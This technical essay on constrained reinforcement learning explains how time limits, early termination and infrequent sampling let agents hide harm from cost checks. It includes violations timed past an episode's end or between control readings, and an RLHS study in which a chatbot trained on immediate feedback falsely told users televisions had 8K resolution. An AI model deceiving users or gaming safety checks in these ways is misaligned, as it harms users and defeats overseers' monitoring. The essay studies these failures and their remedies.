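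A time limit can also make an agent take more risks during the episode itself. In another example by Pardo and colleagues, a car is stuck behind a slow queue and earns a reward only if it reaches an exit in time. Waiting moves it one slot forward with probability 0.5. Overtaking does so with probability 0.8 but has a 10% chance of a collision, which ends the episode. Suppose the car is one slot from the exit. With two steps left, it does best to wait once and overtake only if it has not moved, which succeeds with probability 0.9, compared with 0.88 for overtaking immediately. With one step left, it does best to overtake, because waiting succeeds only half the time. The only penalty for a collision is losing later chances to reach the exit, so a collision at the last step has no penalty.

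### When the agent ends the episode itself

An agent that can end the episode can do so to stop costs from accumulating. Ending the episode removes all future reward and cost, which benefits the agent whenever the rest of the episode has a negative priced value (reward minus λ times cost). Suppose the warehouse robot receives a reward of 0.2 and an average cost of 0.1 per step, and trains with λ = 5. Each step then has a priced value of −0.3, and 500 more steps total −150. If driving into a wall ends the episode and incurs a single cost of 10, crashing has a priced value of −50, so the robot scores higher by crashing than by continuing.

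*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) documents this effect in a simulated pendulum task where the program minimizes costs. Because ending the episode stopped the costs, moving the pendulum in a way that ended the episode became a local optimum, meaning a solution that no small change improves. The paper's advice is to avoid combining termination with negative rewards. A bonus for every step survived removes the problem.

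The size of that bonus matters, however. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, tried bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a simulated two-legged walker. Without a bonus, the walker did not learn a basic gait, and they associate bonuses that are too small with falling forward. With a bonus of 5, it balanced but never took a step. A bonus of 1 gave by far the best results.

A cost budget for each episode makes short episodes look safer. A robot that commits one violation every ten steps records 100 violations in a full episode of 1,000 steps, but only 25 if it crashes at step 250. It would lose the reward from the other 750 steps, so it would crash early only if safer work earned even less. In a constrained algorithm, ending the episode also becomes less attractive once short episodes bring the cost under the budget, because the penalty multiplier λ falls. A designer can detect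 the problem by checking episode length and cost per step as well as total cost.

### Early termination as a safety method

Designers also end episodes early on purpose. *DeepMimic* (2018) trains simulated characters to imitate recorded movements, and ends the episode when certain body parts, such as the torso or head, touch the ground. The character then receives no reward for the remaining time, which discourages falls as long as the ordinary rewards are positive. Ending early also keeps the training data from filling up with characters struggling on the ground.

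*Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) considers an outside observer, such as a person, who may stop the agent in response to its accumulated cost. The paper argues that avoiding termination and maximizing reward are aligned goals, because an agent that runs longer can collect more reward. The strength of this incentive depends on how much reward remains. If each step of a 1,000-step episode brings a reward of 1, the agent loses 900 if it is stopped at step 100, but only 10 if it is stopped at step 990.

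Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, add a final penalty. Their method ends the episode as soon as the running total of costs exceeds the budget and gives the agent a termination reward r_e, usually a negative number. The agent then faces an ordinary problem without a separate constraint. For deterministic systems, they prove that this problem has the same best policy as the constrained one if r_e is low enough. Let V* be the highest reward that a permissible policy can earn, and W the highest reward that any other policy can collect before it breaks the limit. Breaking the limit is never worthwhile if

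$$W + r_e < V^*.$$

If the robot can earn 900 by working in the zone until it exceeds the budget near the end, but only 600 by permissible means, r_e must be below −300.

The experiments included mazes with lava, in which the agent lost 0.1 per step until it reached a goal. An agent that never found the goal would lose 3.2 over the 32 steps of an episode. With r_e = 0, it would lose less by stepping into the lava immediately, as in the pendulum task. Sun and colleagues set r_e to −10 in the mazes, which made the lava worse than wandering. They used −1 in the other tasks and found that lower values made the agent more cautious, reducing both its cost and its reward.

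The agent trained with early termination succeeded in 10 out of 10 runs on easy mazes and 8 out of 10 on hard ones. The best results among the three competing algorithms were 4 out of 10 and 2 out of 10. The agent also had a network that summarized its most recent steps, so early termination may not explain the whole difference. That network was meant to compensate for frequent terminations, which confine the agent to a small part of the state space.

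Since each training episode ends at the violation, the agent never learns what to do afterwards. Sun and colleagues consider this acceptable because an ideal policy never violates the constraint. But a real policy may, and a warehouse robot that has strayed into the zone needs to have learned how to leave. The record also omits how long the harm would have lasted. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) defines its safety problem so that any danger ends the episode, and its cost indicates only whether the state is safe, so a one-second visit to the zone and a day-long blockage have the same cost.

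For tasks with a positive budget, Sun and colleagues usually ended the episode at the first cost, as if the budget were zero. On a car navigation task, this gave lower cost and higher reward than tracking the budget. But an appendix describes a case where it fails. If the agent starts inside a ring of forbidden ground and the budget allows one crossing, an agent trained with a zero budget never learns how to behave outside the ring. The exact version of the method avoids this by adding the remaining budget and the remaining time to the state. However, knowing the remaining time also allows an agent to cause harm that begins just after the time limit, when early termination can't respond to it.

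### Bootstrapping at the cutoff

For tasks that continue beyond the time limit, Pardo and colleagues recommend using the correct target for truncation, so that the algorithm keeps bootstrapping at the last step. Applied to cost, the forecast from step t becomes

$$V_C(s_t)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{T-1}\gamma^{k-t}c_k+\gamma^{T-t}V_C(s_T)\Big].$$

The sum covers the costs inside the episode, and the last term covers everything after it.

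Bootstrapping at the time limit can work very well. After training in episodes of 200 steps, a Hopper agent kept hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another task, a ball had to push a cube to a series of targets. The agent trained for 50 steps at a time, usually enough to reach one target, and in tests of 1,000 steps it far outperformed an agent that treated the time limit as a true end. Reda and colleagues repeated the comparison with another algorithm, TD3, on simulated walking robots. Bootstrapping helped most with Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the time limit more readily.

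These experiments concern reward, but a cost critic learns the same way. Hopping suits the method because it is repetitive. The robot's state at step 200 resembles its state at step 150 of other episodes, and those episodes contain data on what happens next.

If every episode starts with a full battery and the robot never recharges, its charge at step 1,000 is lower than at any earlier step, so the state at the cutoff never occurs earlier in an episode. Bootstrapping updates the estimate for a state s from the estimate for the next state s′. The state at the cutoff appears only as s′, so the algorithm never corrects the estimate for that state from experience.

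Let v be the arbitrary value that the critic assigns to that final state. If the episode contains no costs, training drives the estimate k steps before the cutoff toward γ^k v. More training only makes the earlier estimates more consistent with v, which isn't based on experience. Suppose γ = 0.999, so that discounting alone doesn't hide the harm, and the robot breaks down in the zone at step 1,050 and stays there forever. The correct forecast is 951 at the cutoff and 368 at step 50, when the robot skips its recharge. If v is zero, the critic's forecast is zero at both steps.

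Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that learn from recorded data plus short simulated runs, each starting from a recorded state. They call a state "edge-of-reach" if a run can arrive there at its last step but not at any earlier step, whatever the policy. They tested how much these states can distort reward estimates in a simple two-dimensional world, using 10-step runs for a task that lasts 30 steps. The critic's estimates grew without limit, and the agent ignored the real rewards and headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. When the researchers supplied correct values for only the edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, the agent learned the task.

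Sims and colleagues also tested a leading method on standard benchmarks after replacing its learned simulator with a perfectly accurate one. On three Walker2d datasets, its scores fell from between 88 and 115 to less than 8. The method's penalty for uncertain predictions had accidentally kept the agent away from the edge, and with a perfect simulator that penalty disappeared. On HalfCheetah, scores fell by at most 22%.

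In these experiments, the agents sought out states whose future reward the critic overestimated. By the same logic, an agent under a cost constraint would favor states whose future cost the critic underestimates. The critic's errors at the cutoff would not average out, because training would favor the ones that hide harm.

As a remedy, Sims and colleagues train several critics and use the lowest estimate of future reward, since critics tend to disagree about states they have no data on. With the perfect simulator, this kept the Walker2d scores between 86 and 104. For cost, one would use the highest estimate. The agent would then tend to avoid unfamiliar states, including harmless ones, but it still wouldn't learn what happens there. The critics could also all be wrong in the same direction, for example if they all estimate the same future cost for a nearly empty battery as for a half-full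 one.

### Changing where episodes start and stop

Longer episodes capture more late harm. If harm follows a decision after k steps, an episode of T steps can capture it only for decisions made in the first T − k steps. With a delay of 1,000 steps, a 1,000-step episode captures the harm from none of its decisions, a 2,000-step episode from half of them, and a 10,000-step episode from 90%. But for the same amount of experience, episodes that are ten times as long give the agent only a tenth as many fresh starts. Pardo and colleagues favor short episodes because these expose the agent to more varied situations.

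Random episode lengths make it harder for an agent to time harm to the end of an episode. In the Last Moment problem with a cost, suppose an episode is equally likely to last any number of steps from 1,001 to 2,000, and the agent knows only the current step. Under a budget of zero, it can jump only at step 1,999, which one episode in a thousand reaches. With a fixed length, it could jump in every episode. A budget of 25 weakens the protection, because the best plan is then to jump at step 1,776, which 22% of episodes reach.

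Starting some episodes where others end, for example with a nearly empty battery, addresses the blind spot of bootstrapping more directly because it gives the critic data on what happens next. Pardo and colleagues recommend randomizing the starting states when episodes are too short to explore everything from a fixed start.

Reda and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks of starting episodes from a wider range of poses on four simulated robots. Normally, each episode starts in almost the same pose. For the broad version, they drew each joint angle at random from its whole possible range for Ant and HalfCheetah, 30% of that range for Hopper and 50% for Walker2D. The table gives the reward in testing.

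| Robot | Narrow starts in training and testing | Narrow in training, broad in testing | Broad starts in training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,422 | 1,647 | 3,139 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,808 | 2,118 | 2,002 |
| Hopper | 2,300 | 761 | 1,358 |
| Walker2D | 2,459 | 199 | 1,793 |

Agents that had trained only from the usual pose did much worse from unfamiliar ones, and Walker2D's performance fell the most. Training from a broad range of poses helped three of the four robots when they were tested across that range. But this task is harder to learn, and no robot matched the reward it had earned with a narrow range of starting poses. A designer can also easily randomize joint angles without knowing what will go wrong. But to include the warehouse breakdown, the designer would have to think of starting some episodes with a low battery, and a real robot would have to run its battery down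 before each of them.

### Requiring every plan to end safely

Model predictive control has the same problem. At each step, the controller uses a model to plan N steps ahead, takes the first action, and plans again from the new state. A plan can be safe for all N steps and still make a collision at step N+1 unavoidable.

The usual safeguard is a terminal safe set, a group of states in which a simple backup controller can keep the system forever without breaking the constraint. Every plan must end in this set. If F is the set, f(x,a) the state that follows x after action a, and κ the backup controller, the requirements are

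$$x_N\in F,\qquad\text{and for every } x\in F:\quad x \text{ is safe and } f(x,\kappa(x))\in F .$$

The guarantee follows by induction. Suppose the controller has a safe plan of N actions that ends in F. After taking the first action, it can keep the other N − 1 and add the backup action at the end. This new plan is also safe and also ends in F. The controller therefore always has a safe plan, even though it never plans more than N steps ahead. The argument assumes an accurate model and no unexpected disturbances.

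In the Last Moment problem, the safe set contains only state A, so the jump is never allowed. For Hopper, a safe set of steady upright poses would exclude the final leap. For the warehouse robot, the safe set could be the states in which it is parked at a working charger outside the zone. The robot could then skip a recharge only if it could still reach such a charger within the planning horizon on its remaining charge.

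A short horizon makes this rule too strict. With N = 300, the robot must refuse a delivery that would leave it 350 steps from the nearest charger, even if its battery would last another 500 steps. A larger safe set would allow more deliveries, but the designer would have to prove that the backup controller works from every state in it.

A designer can use a similar idea in reinforcement learning by adding a large cost whenever an episode ends outside the safe set. With a budget of 25 and a final cost of 1,000, at most 2.5% of episodes can end that way. This cost would also apply if the time limit interrupted a safe delivery. An agent that knows how much time is left would therefore learn to return to the charger before the episode ends, which wastes some work but avoids a later breakdown that would go uncounted.

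### When people give feedback before the consequences

Language models can have a similar cutoff in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), evaluators judge a model's responses, and training makes the preferred kind of response more likely. If evaluators judge a conversation as soon as it ends, they can't yet know whether the model's advice was good.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, separate the conversation from the later period when the user acts on the advice and experiences the results. An immediate rating depends on the evaluator's prediction of that later period. This prediction has the same role as a critic's estimate at the cutoff, with the added weakness that the model's own words influence it. A chatbot can therefore earn a better rating by making a product sound better than it is.

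Their alternative is to simulate the user's decision and its outcome, then show the evaluator the outcome before asking for feedback. The simulation may be inaccurate, but its errors don't depend on how the chatbot described the product, so the chatbot gains nothing by giving a misleading description.

They tested the idea with chatbots that gave advice on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the features of three products, but the user had to ask about them. The user's true utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. They trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and used a larger model to play the user and the evaluator and to simulate the outcomes. They collected 10,000 training comparisons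 for each task.

During training with immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while true utility fell, becoming negative in the shopping task. In one example, the chatbot falsely told a user that two televisions had 8K resolution. With simulated outcomes, satisfaction and utility rose together, and the chatbot truthfully told the user that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people in the shopping task. Participants rated the chatbot after choosing, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product. The regret rate is the share who returned it.

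| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so an evaluation that stopped there would have missed the difference. The two chatbots differed in whether the evaluator saw an outcome before giving feedback, so the study is good evidence that an early cutoff can reward harmful behavior. It is not a direct test of constrained reinforcement learning, because the experiment had no cost budget and no time limit in the usual sense.

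The harm in this study was also unusually easy to reveal. The products were fictional, and a single fact about the purchase showed whether the advice had been good. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences develop in several stages over a long period. Such a simulation also has to end at some point, and the evaluator won't see any harm that comes after that.

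## How violations pass between two control steps

A terminal safe set controls where each plan ends, and a limit at every step controls the states along the way. Both depend on how often the program reads the state. The warehouse robot moves continuously, but its program reads the state only every Δ seconds, and the robot holds each action until the next reading:

$$\dot x(t) = f\big(x(t),u_k\big),\qquad u_k=\pi\big(x(k\Delta)\big),\qquad k\Delta\le t<(k+1)\Delta .$$

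Here f gives the rate at which the state x changes, and u_k is the action that the policy π picks at control step k. Control engineers call this a sampled-data system, and they call the holding of the action a zero-order hold. Singletary, Chen and Ames (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays*, point out that a safety condition must be met for the whole time that the system holds an action. With the safety margin g, which is negative inside the forbidden zone, this means

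$$g\big(x(k\Delta+\tau)\big)\ge 0\quad\text{for every }\tau\text{ from }0\text{ to }\Delta .$$

A check at each control step tests only the two ends of this interval.

The hold also delays any correction. If a robot moves at 2 m/s and takes one reading per second, it travels almost two metres before it can react to a person who steps in front of it just after a reading.

Engineers often ignore the difference because, as Singletary and colleagues note, many robots run their control loops more than 1,000 times per second. Learned policies usually act less often. *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2021) reports 0.008 to 0.05 seconds between decisions in a widely used set of simulated robot tasks. Faster sampling makes violations smaller but doesn't rule them out. In *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (Bahati,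 Ong and Ames, 2023), a simulated car's cruise control started exactly at its safety limit and broke it at every sampling frequency shown.

Recent methods with formal guarantees can still allow violations between control steps. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* states its constraint at control steps, and safety between them follows only if the control rate is high enough and the system changes smoothly. *OcclusionCBF* (2026), a method for steering robots among moving obstacles they can't yet see, has a proof that covers every moment of the planned motion. But its program enforces the constraint only at sampled times, so violations can still occur between them.

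### How far a robot can go between two readings

Suppose the warehouse robot moves at 2 m/s and its program reads its position every 0.1 seconds. The robot moves 0.2 metres between readings. If a forbidden strip is 0.1 metres wide, one reading can fall just before the strip and the next past it. The robot has crossed the strip, but the program recorded a cost of 0 both times.

A robot moving at speed v can cross a strip of width w unrecorded if w is less than vΔ, the distance the robot travels between control steps. This condition treats the robot as a point. If the program tests the robot's whole outline, it always detects the crossing when the robot's length plus the strip's width is at least vΔ.

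If the robot's arrival time is independent of when the readings are taken, the program misses half of the crossings, but the average cost is still correct. Each crossing takes 0.05 seconds and has an average cost of 0.5, and a cost of 1 represents 0.1 seconds in the strip. A budget on average cost therefore limits the time in the strip as intended.

A path can also enter the zone and leave again on the same side. Suppose the robot is exactly on the boundary at one reading, moving inward, and holds a constant acceleration a that pushes it back out. If it is on the boundary again at the next reading, its distance from the boundary in between is

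$$y(\tau) = -\tfrac12\,a\,\tau(\Delta-\tau),$$

where negative numbers are inside the zone. The robot is deepest halfway through, at τ = Δ/2, where it has intruded by aΔ²/8. With a = 5 m/s² and Δ = 0.5 s, that is 0.16 metres. The robot enters and leaves at 1.25 m/s.

The robot could then reverse its acceleration, swing the same distance out of the zone and return to the boundary half a second later. A robot that keeps alternating spends half of its time inside the zone, yet every reading shows it on the boundary and the recorded cost is zero.

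Halving the interval Δ between readings halves the width of the strip that the robot can cross unrecorded, but it cuts the depth of the intrusion to a quarter. With readings every 0.1 seconds, the same acceleration allows an intrusion of only 6 millimetres. However, aΔ²/8 is a safe upper limit only for a single straight boundary. It does not apply to a corner, or to a thin strip with the two readings on opposite sides.

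### Why optimization finds these gaps

A path that is safe at every moment is also safe at every reading, but the reverse isn't true. An optimizer that checks only the readings therefore chooses from a larger set of paths. If J is the quantity to minimize, such as travel time or fuel, then

$$\min_{\text{safe at the readings}} J\;\le\;\min_{\text{safe throughout}} J .$$

The two sides are equal if the constraint doesn't affect the best path. But a constraint usually matters because breaking it would save something, and a path can then gain part of that saving by breaking the constraint between readings.

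This is clearest at corners. Suppose the robot moves one metre between readings and must get around a right-angled corner of the forbidden zone. It can be beside one edge at one reading and the other edge at the next. The straight line between these positions is 1 metre long, compared with 1.41 metres along the edges, and passes up to 0.35 metres inside the zone. The shortest path that is safe at every reading therefore cuts the corner.

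A learning agent can find the same advantage by trial and error. If the robot is on course for a reading in the middle of the strip, changing its speed by slightly more than 2.5% during the second before the crossing moves that reading outside the strip. Crossings at suitable speeds have no recorded cost, so the algorithm reinforces them, as long as the policy receives position information precise enough to time them. The readings then depend on the robot's movements, and the average record is no longer correct.

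*Real-Time Quad-Rotor Path Planning Using Convex Optimization and Compound State-Triggered Constraints* (2019) describes simulations in which a pair of quad-rotor drones had to carry a load past several obstacles, one of which always stood on the straight line to the goal. With 15 time points per path, almost every plan violated constraints between time points, because the pair could "jump" through an obstacle in a single step. Avoiding this appeared to require either a lower top speed or at least 25 time points, which took longer to compute. Merkt (2019) illustrates the same problem with Valkyrie, a NASA humanoid robot with 38 degrees of freedom. A coarse check accepts a movement even though the robot hits something between two checked postures.

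In *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-Time Constraint Satisfaction*, Elango, Luo and colleagues (2024) measured how much an optimizer gains when constraints apply only at certain time points. They planned each path once with constraints of that kind and once with their own method, which adds up the squared size of every violation over the whole path, including the time between points, and requires the total to be almost zero. They then simulated the motion that each plan would produce.

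| Task | Objective, constraints at time points only | Objective, constraints throughout | Limits broken between time points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding fixed obstacles | 5.06 | 47.91 | Minimum acceleration |
| Rocket landing, with rotation | 170.1 kg | 180.5 kg | Thrust and tilt |
| Rocket landing, without rotation | 351 kg | 352.4 kg | Angle of approach and minimum thrust |

Lower scores are better, and the plans that broke the limits scored lower in all three tasks. Their scores were 89% lower in the obstacle task and 5.8% and 0.4% lower in the landing tasks. In the obstacle task, the planner lowered its score by accelerating less than the required minimum, not by hitting an obstacle.

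The last task gives the clearest evidence, although its difference is the smallest. It is convex, so any locally best path is also the best overall, and the optimizer saved 1.4 kg of fuel there by checking less. The first two tasks can have several locally best paths, so the two methods may have settled on different ones for reasons unrelated to the gaps.

When Elango and colleagues made the obstacles move back and forth, checking only the time points did not produce a physically meaningful path at all. They attribute this to aliasing, in which widely spaced readings misrepresent a motion. For example, an obstacle that swings across an aisle once per second appears to stand still if the program checks its position once per second.

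### Rules against cutting corners

Early planners made every obstacle larger and used short time steps. Longer steps required larger obstacles, which could close narrow passages and leave some problems with no solution. *Inter-sample avoidance in trajectory optimizers using mixed-integer linear programming* (Richards and Turnbull, 2015) gives a simple alternative for obstacles with straight edges. The usual constraint requires a vehicle to be on the outer side of at least one edge at each step. The paper's rule requires it to be on the outer side of the same edge at two consecutive steps. The straight line between the two positions then stays on that side, so it can't touch the obstacle.

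The rule makes some safe paths impossible. A vehicle below a rectangular building can't go directly to a position on its right, even if the line between them misses the corner. It must first stop at a position that is both below the building and to its right. *Improved Corner Cutting Constraints for Mixed-Integer Motion Planning* (Caregnato-Neto and Ferreira, 2025) instead requires only that some point on the line between the two positions is outside both edges. The path is then safe because it stays outside one edge up to that point and outside the other edge after it. The paper compares two versions in 400 random scenes with four to six obstacles each. One version tests five fixed points on the line, and the other lets the optimizer choose any point.

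| Rule | Average objective | Average solving time | Longest solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same edge at both steps | 5.32 | 2.6 s | 32 s |
| One of five fixed points | 4.59 | 14.8 s | 483 s |
| Any point on the line | 4.44 | 18.9 s | 277 s |

The objective is mainly the number of time steps until arrival, plus a small penalty for acceleration. The most flexible rule improved it by 17% but took about seven times as long to solve. Caregnato-Neto and Ferreira consider only one of the three rules, Richards and Turnbull's, fast enough for a vehicle that replans as it moves.

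All three rules assume that the vehicle moves in a straight line between steps, although Richards and Turnbull also describe an extension for curved paths. Elango and colleagues count that work and the method in *Trajectory optimization with inter-sample obstacle avoidance via successive convexification* (Dueri, Mao and colleagues, 2017) among those that satisfy constraints continuously, but only for a restricted class of systems.

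### When one decision lasts several steps

In many training programs, the agent makes one decision and the simulator repeats the action for several shorter steps. Kalyanakrishnan, Aravindan and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that agents learn much better policies this way on many Atari video games, in some cases with 180 frames per decision. At 60 frames per second, that is three seconds without a new observation. Repetition loses some reward because the agent can't adjust its action, but the loss can be worth accepting because the agent has fewer decisions to learn. They derive an upper limit on this loss. Their analysis concerns reward, and an agent that loses little reward by repeating an action for three seconds may still do harm in that time.

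How much of this harm the program records depends on how it combines the costs of the short steps. Suppose the warehouse robot decides once per second, and each decision covers ten simulator steps of 0.1 seconds. Crossing a 1.5-metre corner of the zone at 2 m/s takes 0.75 seconds, or seven to eight simulator steps. A program that adds up the costs of all ten steps records a cost of 7 or 8. A program that reads only the final state of each decision records at most 1, and if the timing is random, it misses a quarter of the crossings. In both cases the robot can't turn back during the second, but with the full sum it can learn not to start the crossing.

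The meaning of an action can also change while the simulator repeats it. *Elements of Effective Deep Reinforcement Learning towards Tactical Driving Decision Making* (2018) gives the example of a car that moves into the lane on its right. "Switch right" means moving to the neighboring lane until the car crosses the lane marking, when the same command starts to mean moving one lane further. The paper's solution is to issue the command once and follow it with empty actions.

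An agent that chooses how long to hold each action still cannot respond to a surprise until that time is up. Park and colleagues show the problem with an alarm that goes off at a random moment. The agent must press a button soon after the alarm, but not before it, or receive a large penalty. If it has to fix the length of each action in advance, it can respond in time only by making every action very short.

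Their method, Safe Action Repetition, lets the agent choose a distance instead of a duration. At state s_i it picks an action and a radius d_i, and it repeats the action as long as the current state s satisfies

$$\text{distance}(s,s_i)\le d_i .$$

The agent repeats its action until the state leaves this region, then makes a new decision. An alarm or a sudden push changes the state abruptly, which ends the repetition at once. On a balancing task, the agent learned to use large regions when moving slowly and small ones when moving fast.

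Park and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robots with simulator steps from 0.0005 to 0.05 seconds. Its performance mostly didn't depend on the step length. At the shortest steps, it made about one decision for every 17 simulator steps. When random pushes or noisy actions disturbed the robots, it did better on most tasks than a method that chose a duration for each action.

These results show that an agent can respond quickly without deciding at every step, but they don't show that it avoids forbidden places. The agent learns the size of its "safe region" from reward alone, and the experiments had no cost constraint. A narrow forbidden strip could lie entirely inside the region, and the robot would cross it without making a new decision.

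*Learning When to Act* (2026) compares two ways of adding safety to agents that choose how long to hold an action. In one, a separate controller replaces any action that would break a safety condition one step ahead, so that condition was never violated. The other subtracts λ times the cost from the reward. On a simulated quad-rotor, its violation rate was 35.4% with the best policy saved during training and 59.4% with the final policy. The penalty also made the agent hedge by holding its actions more briefly.

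Medical treatment has much longer gaps, because doctors can examine a patient only so often. In *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) simulated a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and allowed eight examinations. The patient's blood lactate had to stay below 8.5 mmol/L. When the examinations were evenly spaced, the constrained learning algorithm CPO met the safety requirement in only 0.6% of 500 runs. When the agent also chose when to examine the patient and kept a margin below the limit, it met the requirement in every run.

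Gaps between examinations don't explain all of this large difference. The safety rate covers only the period after a critical time, 20 hours into the treatment. With even spacing, the average lactate level was 8.53, already above the limit, so many of the violations were probably visible at the examinations too. Choosing the timing was also not enough on its own. Two algorithms that chose it without a safety constraint met the requirement in 26% and 3% of runs.

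### How the control rate changes discounting, horizon and budget

More frequent control steps shrink the sampling gap. But designers usually specify the discount factor, episode length and budget in steps, so raising the control rate changes how much time each one covers. The table applies the same settings at three control rates: γ = 0.99, episodes of 1,000 steps, and an undiscounted budget of 25 with a cost of 1 for each step in the zone.

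| Quantity | Step every 0.5 s | Step every 0.1 s | Step every 0.02 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between readings at 2 m/s | 1 m | 0.2 m | 0.04 m |
| Intrusion between readings at 5 m/s² | 0.16 m | 6 mm | 0.25 mm |
| Effective horizon | 50 s | 10 s | 2 s |
| Weight of harm 20 s away | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.00004 |
| Length of an episode | 500 s | 100 s | 20 s |
| Time in the zone that the budget allows | 12.5 s | 2.5 s | 0.5 s |

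With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, harm that comes 20 seconds after a decision has a weight of 0.99²⁰⁰, or 0.13, at 10 steps per second. At 50 steps per second, the same harm is 1,000 steps away and has a weight of 0.00004. If a designer raises the control rate to catch the robot crossing a thin strip, the later breakdown therefore counts for almost nothing in the constraint.

To keep the same weight per second, the discount factor must move closer to 1. Five short steps have to discount as much as one long step did, so the new factor is

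$$\gamma' = \gamma^{1/5} = 0.99^{1/5}\approx 0.998 .$$

The weight after 1,000 short steps is then 0.13 again, and the effective horizon is about 500 steps, or 10 seconds. In general, when the step length changes from Δ to Δ′, the discount factor must change from γ to γ^{Δ′/Δ}. Equivalently, Park and colleagues fix a discount factor per second and raise it to the power of the step length.

Correcting the discount factor alone is not enough, because the episode still ends after 1,000 steps. At 10 steps per second, the episode lasts 100 seconds, so harm that comes 20 seconds after a decision is recorded for the first 80% of decisions. At 50 steps per second, the episode lasts only 20 seconds, so the same harm comes after the end for every decision, even the first, and is left out of the recorded sum. The designer has to extend the episode to 5,000 steps to restore the original coverage.

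The budget must also rise. Suppose the robot breaks down in the zone 20 seconds after a decision and stays there indefinitely, in a run with no time limit. At 10 steps per second, the discounted cost at the decision is 13.4, well within a discounted budget of 25. At 50 steps per second with the corrected discount factor, the same breakdown has a discounted cost of 66.7, because the program counts five times as many steps in the zone. An unchanged budget would forbid behavior that was acceptable before. The undiscounted budget must rise by a factor of 5, to 125. For the discounted budget, the exact factor is (1 − γ)/(1 − γ′), or 4.98.

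The budget needs adjusting for the control rate only when the cost recurs at every step. If the program records a cost of 1 once per collision, 25 collisions add up to 25 at any control rate, so the budget should stay the same. A limit on the average cost per step also stays the same if it represents the share of time spent in the zone.

A designer can avoid rescaling the budget by measuring cost in seconds. Park and colleagues multiply the reward rate by the step length, and the same can be done with cost. Each reading in the zone then adds 0.1 to the cost at 10 steps per second and 0.02 at 50, so a budget of 2.5 means 2.5 seconds at either rate. If the program instead records a cost of 1 at every step in the zone, and the reward comes once per parcel, a designer using a fixed Lagrange multiplier would have to cut it to a fifth when moving from 10 to 50 steps per second. Otherwise the penalty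 for a second in the zone would rise fivefold.

With all these corrections, the faster controller has nearly the same constraint as before, but learning becomes harder. The critic needs about 2,300 updates to bring its error bound down to 0.01 with γ = 0.998, compared with about 460 with γ = 0.99. A 100-second episode also contains five times as many decisions.

Shorter time steps also cause problems for policy gradient methods, which estimate from sampled episodes how to change the policy. Park and colleagues prove that, in an environment with enough randomness, the variance of the basic estimate is at least proportional to the number of control steps per second, so going from 10 to 50 steps per second makes this minimum five times as large. Exploration suffers too, because many small random actions tend to cancel out and leave the robot close to where it started. *Accuracy of Discretely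 Sampled Stochastic Policies in Continuous-time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites several studies in which algorithms designed for discrete steps became unstable at high frequencies.

Where a simulator allows it, the program can record costs more often than the agent makes decisions. If the warehouse robot decides 10 times per second and the simulator checks its position 50 times per second, the readings are 0.04 metres apart, so the program records every crossing of the 0.1-metre strip at least twice. If the program discounts per decision, γ = 0.99 still gives an effective horizon of 10 seconds. The agent receives the costs recorded during its last action, but it can't change that action before the next decision.

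## Keeping a constraint satisfied between samples

A program that reads the state only at control steps can still guarantee safety between them if it knows how fast the situation can change. Let g(x) be the safety margin, such as the robot's distance in metres from the forbidden zone, and suppose that g can't change by more than L per second. At any time τ between one reading and the next, the margin is then at least

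$$g\big(x(k\Delta+\tau)\big)\;\ge\; g\big(x(k\Delta)\big)-L\tau\;\ge\; g\big(x(k\Delta)\big)-L\Delta .$$

If the margin is at least LΔ at a control step, the robot stays out of the zone for the whole interval that follows. When g is a distance, L is the robot's top speed. At 2 m/s, the robot must be at least 0.2 metres from the zone if it takes readings every 0.1 seconds, and at least 1 metre away if it takes them every 0.5 seconds.

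This rule can be very strict. With readings every 0.5 seconds, it requires the robot to stay a metre from the forbidden zone. If an aisle is 1.8 metres wide with the zone on both sides, no position in it is a metre from both edges, so the robot may not enter, even to drive straight down the middle. The rule guards against a robot that turns toward the zone at full speed just after a reading. A robot whose acceleration is at most 5 m/s² can't turn that sharply. By the earlier formula aΔ²/8, it can intrude by at most 0.16 metres across a straight boundary if it is outside the zone at both readings.

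A planner that checks a complete path in advance needs only half the margin, LΔ/2, because no moment is more than Δ/2 from the nearest reading. A robot in operation doesn't have its next reading yet, so it needs the full margin, LΔ. It also needs an action that will restore that margin by the next control step, which the inequality alone doesn't provide.

### Control barrier functions and held actions

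Control engineers often choose such actions with a control barrier function, which is a safety margin combined with a rule that limits how fast it may shrink. Writing ġ for the margin's rate of change, the simplest rule is

$$\dot g \;\ge\; -\alpha\, g .$$

With α = 1 per second, a robot two metres from the zone may approach it at up to 2 m/s, but at half a metre the limit is 0.5 m/s. The margin can shrink exponentially but never reaches zero. The rule usually serves as a filter on another controller, such as a learned policy. That controller proposes an action, and the filter selects the closest action that satisfies the rule. The rule applies for as long as the robot runs, so it has no discount factor or last step.

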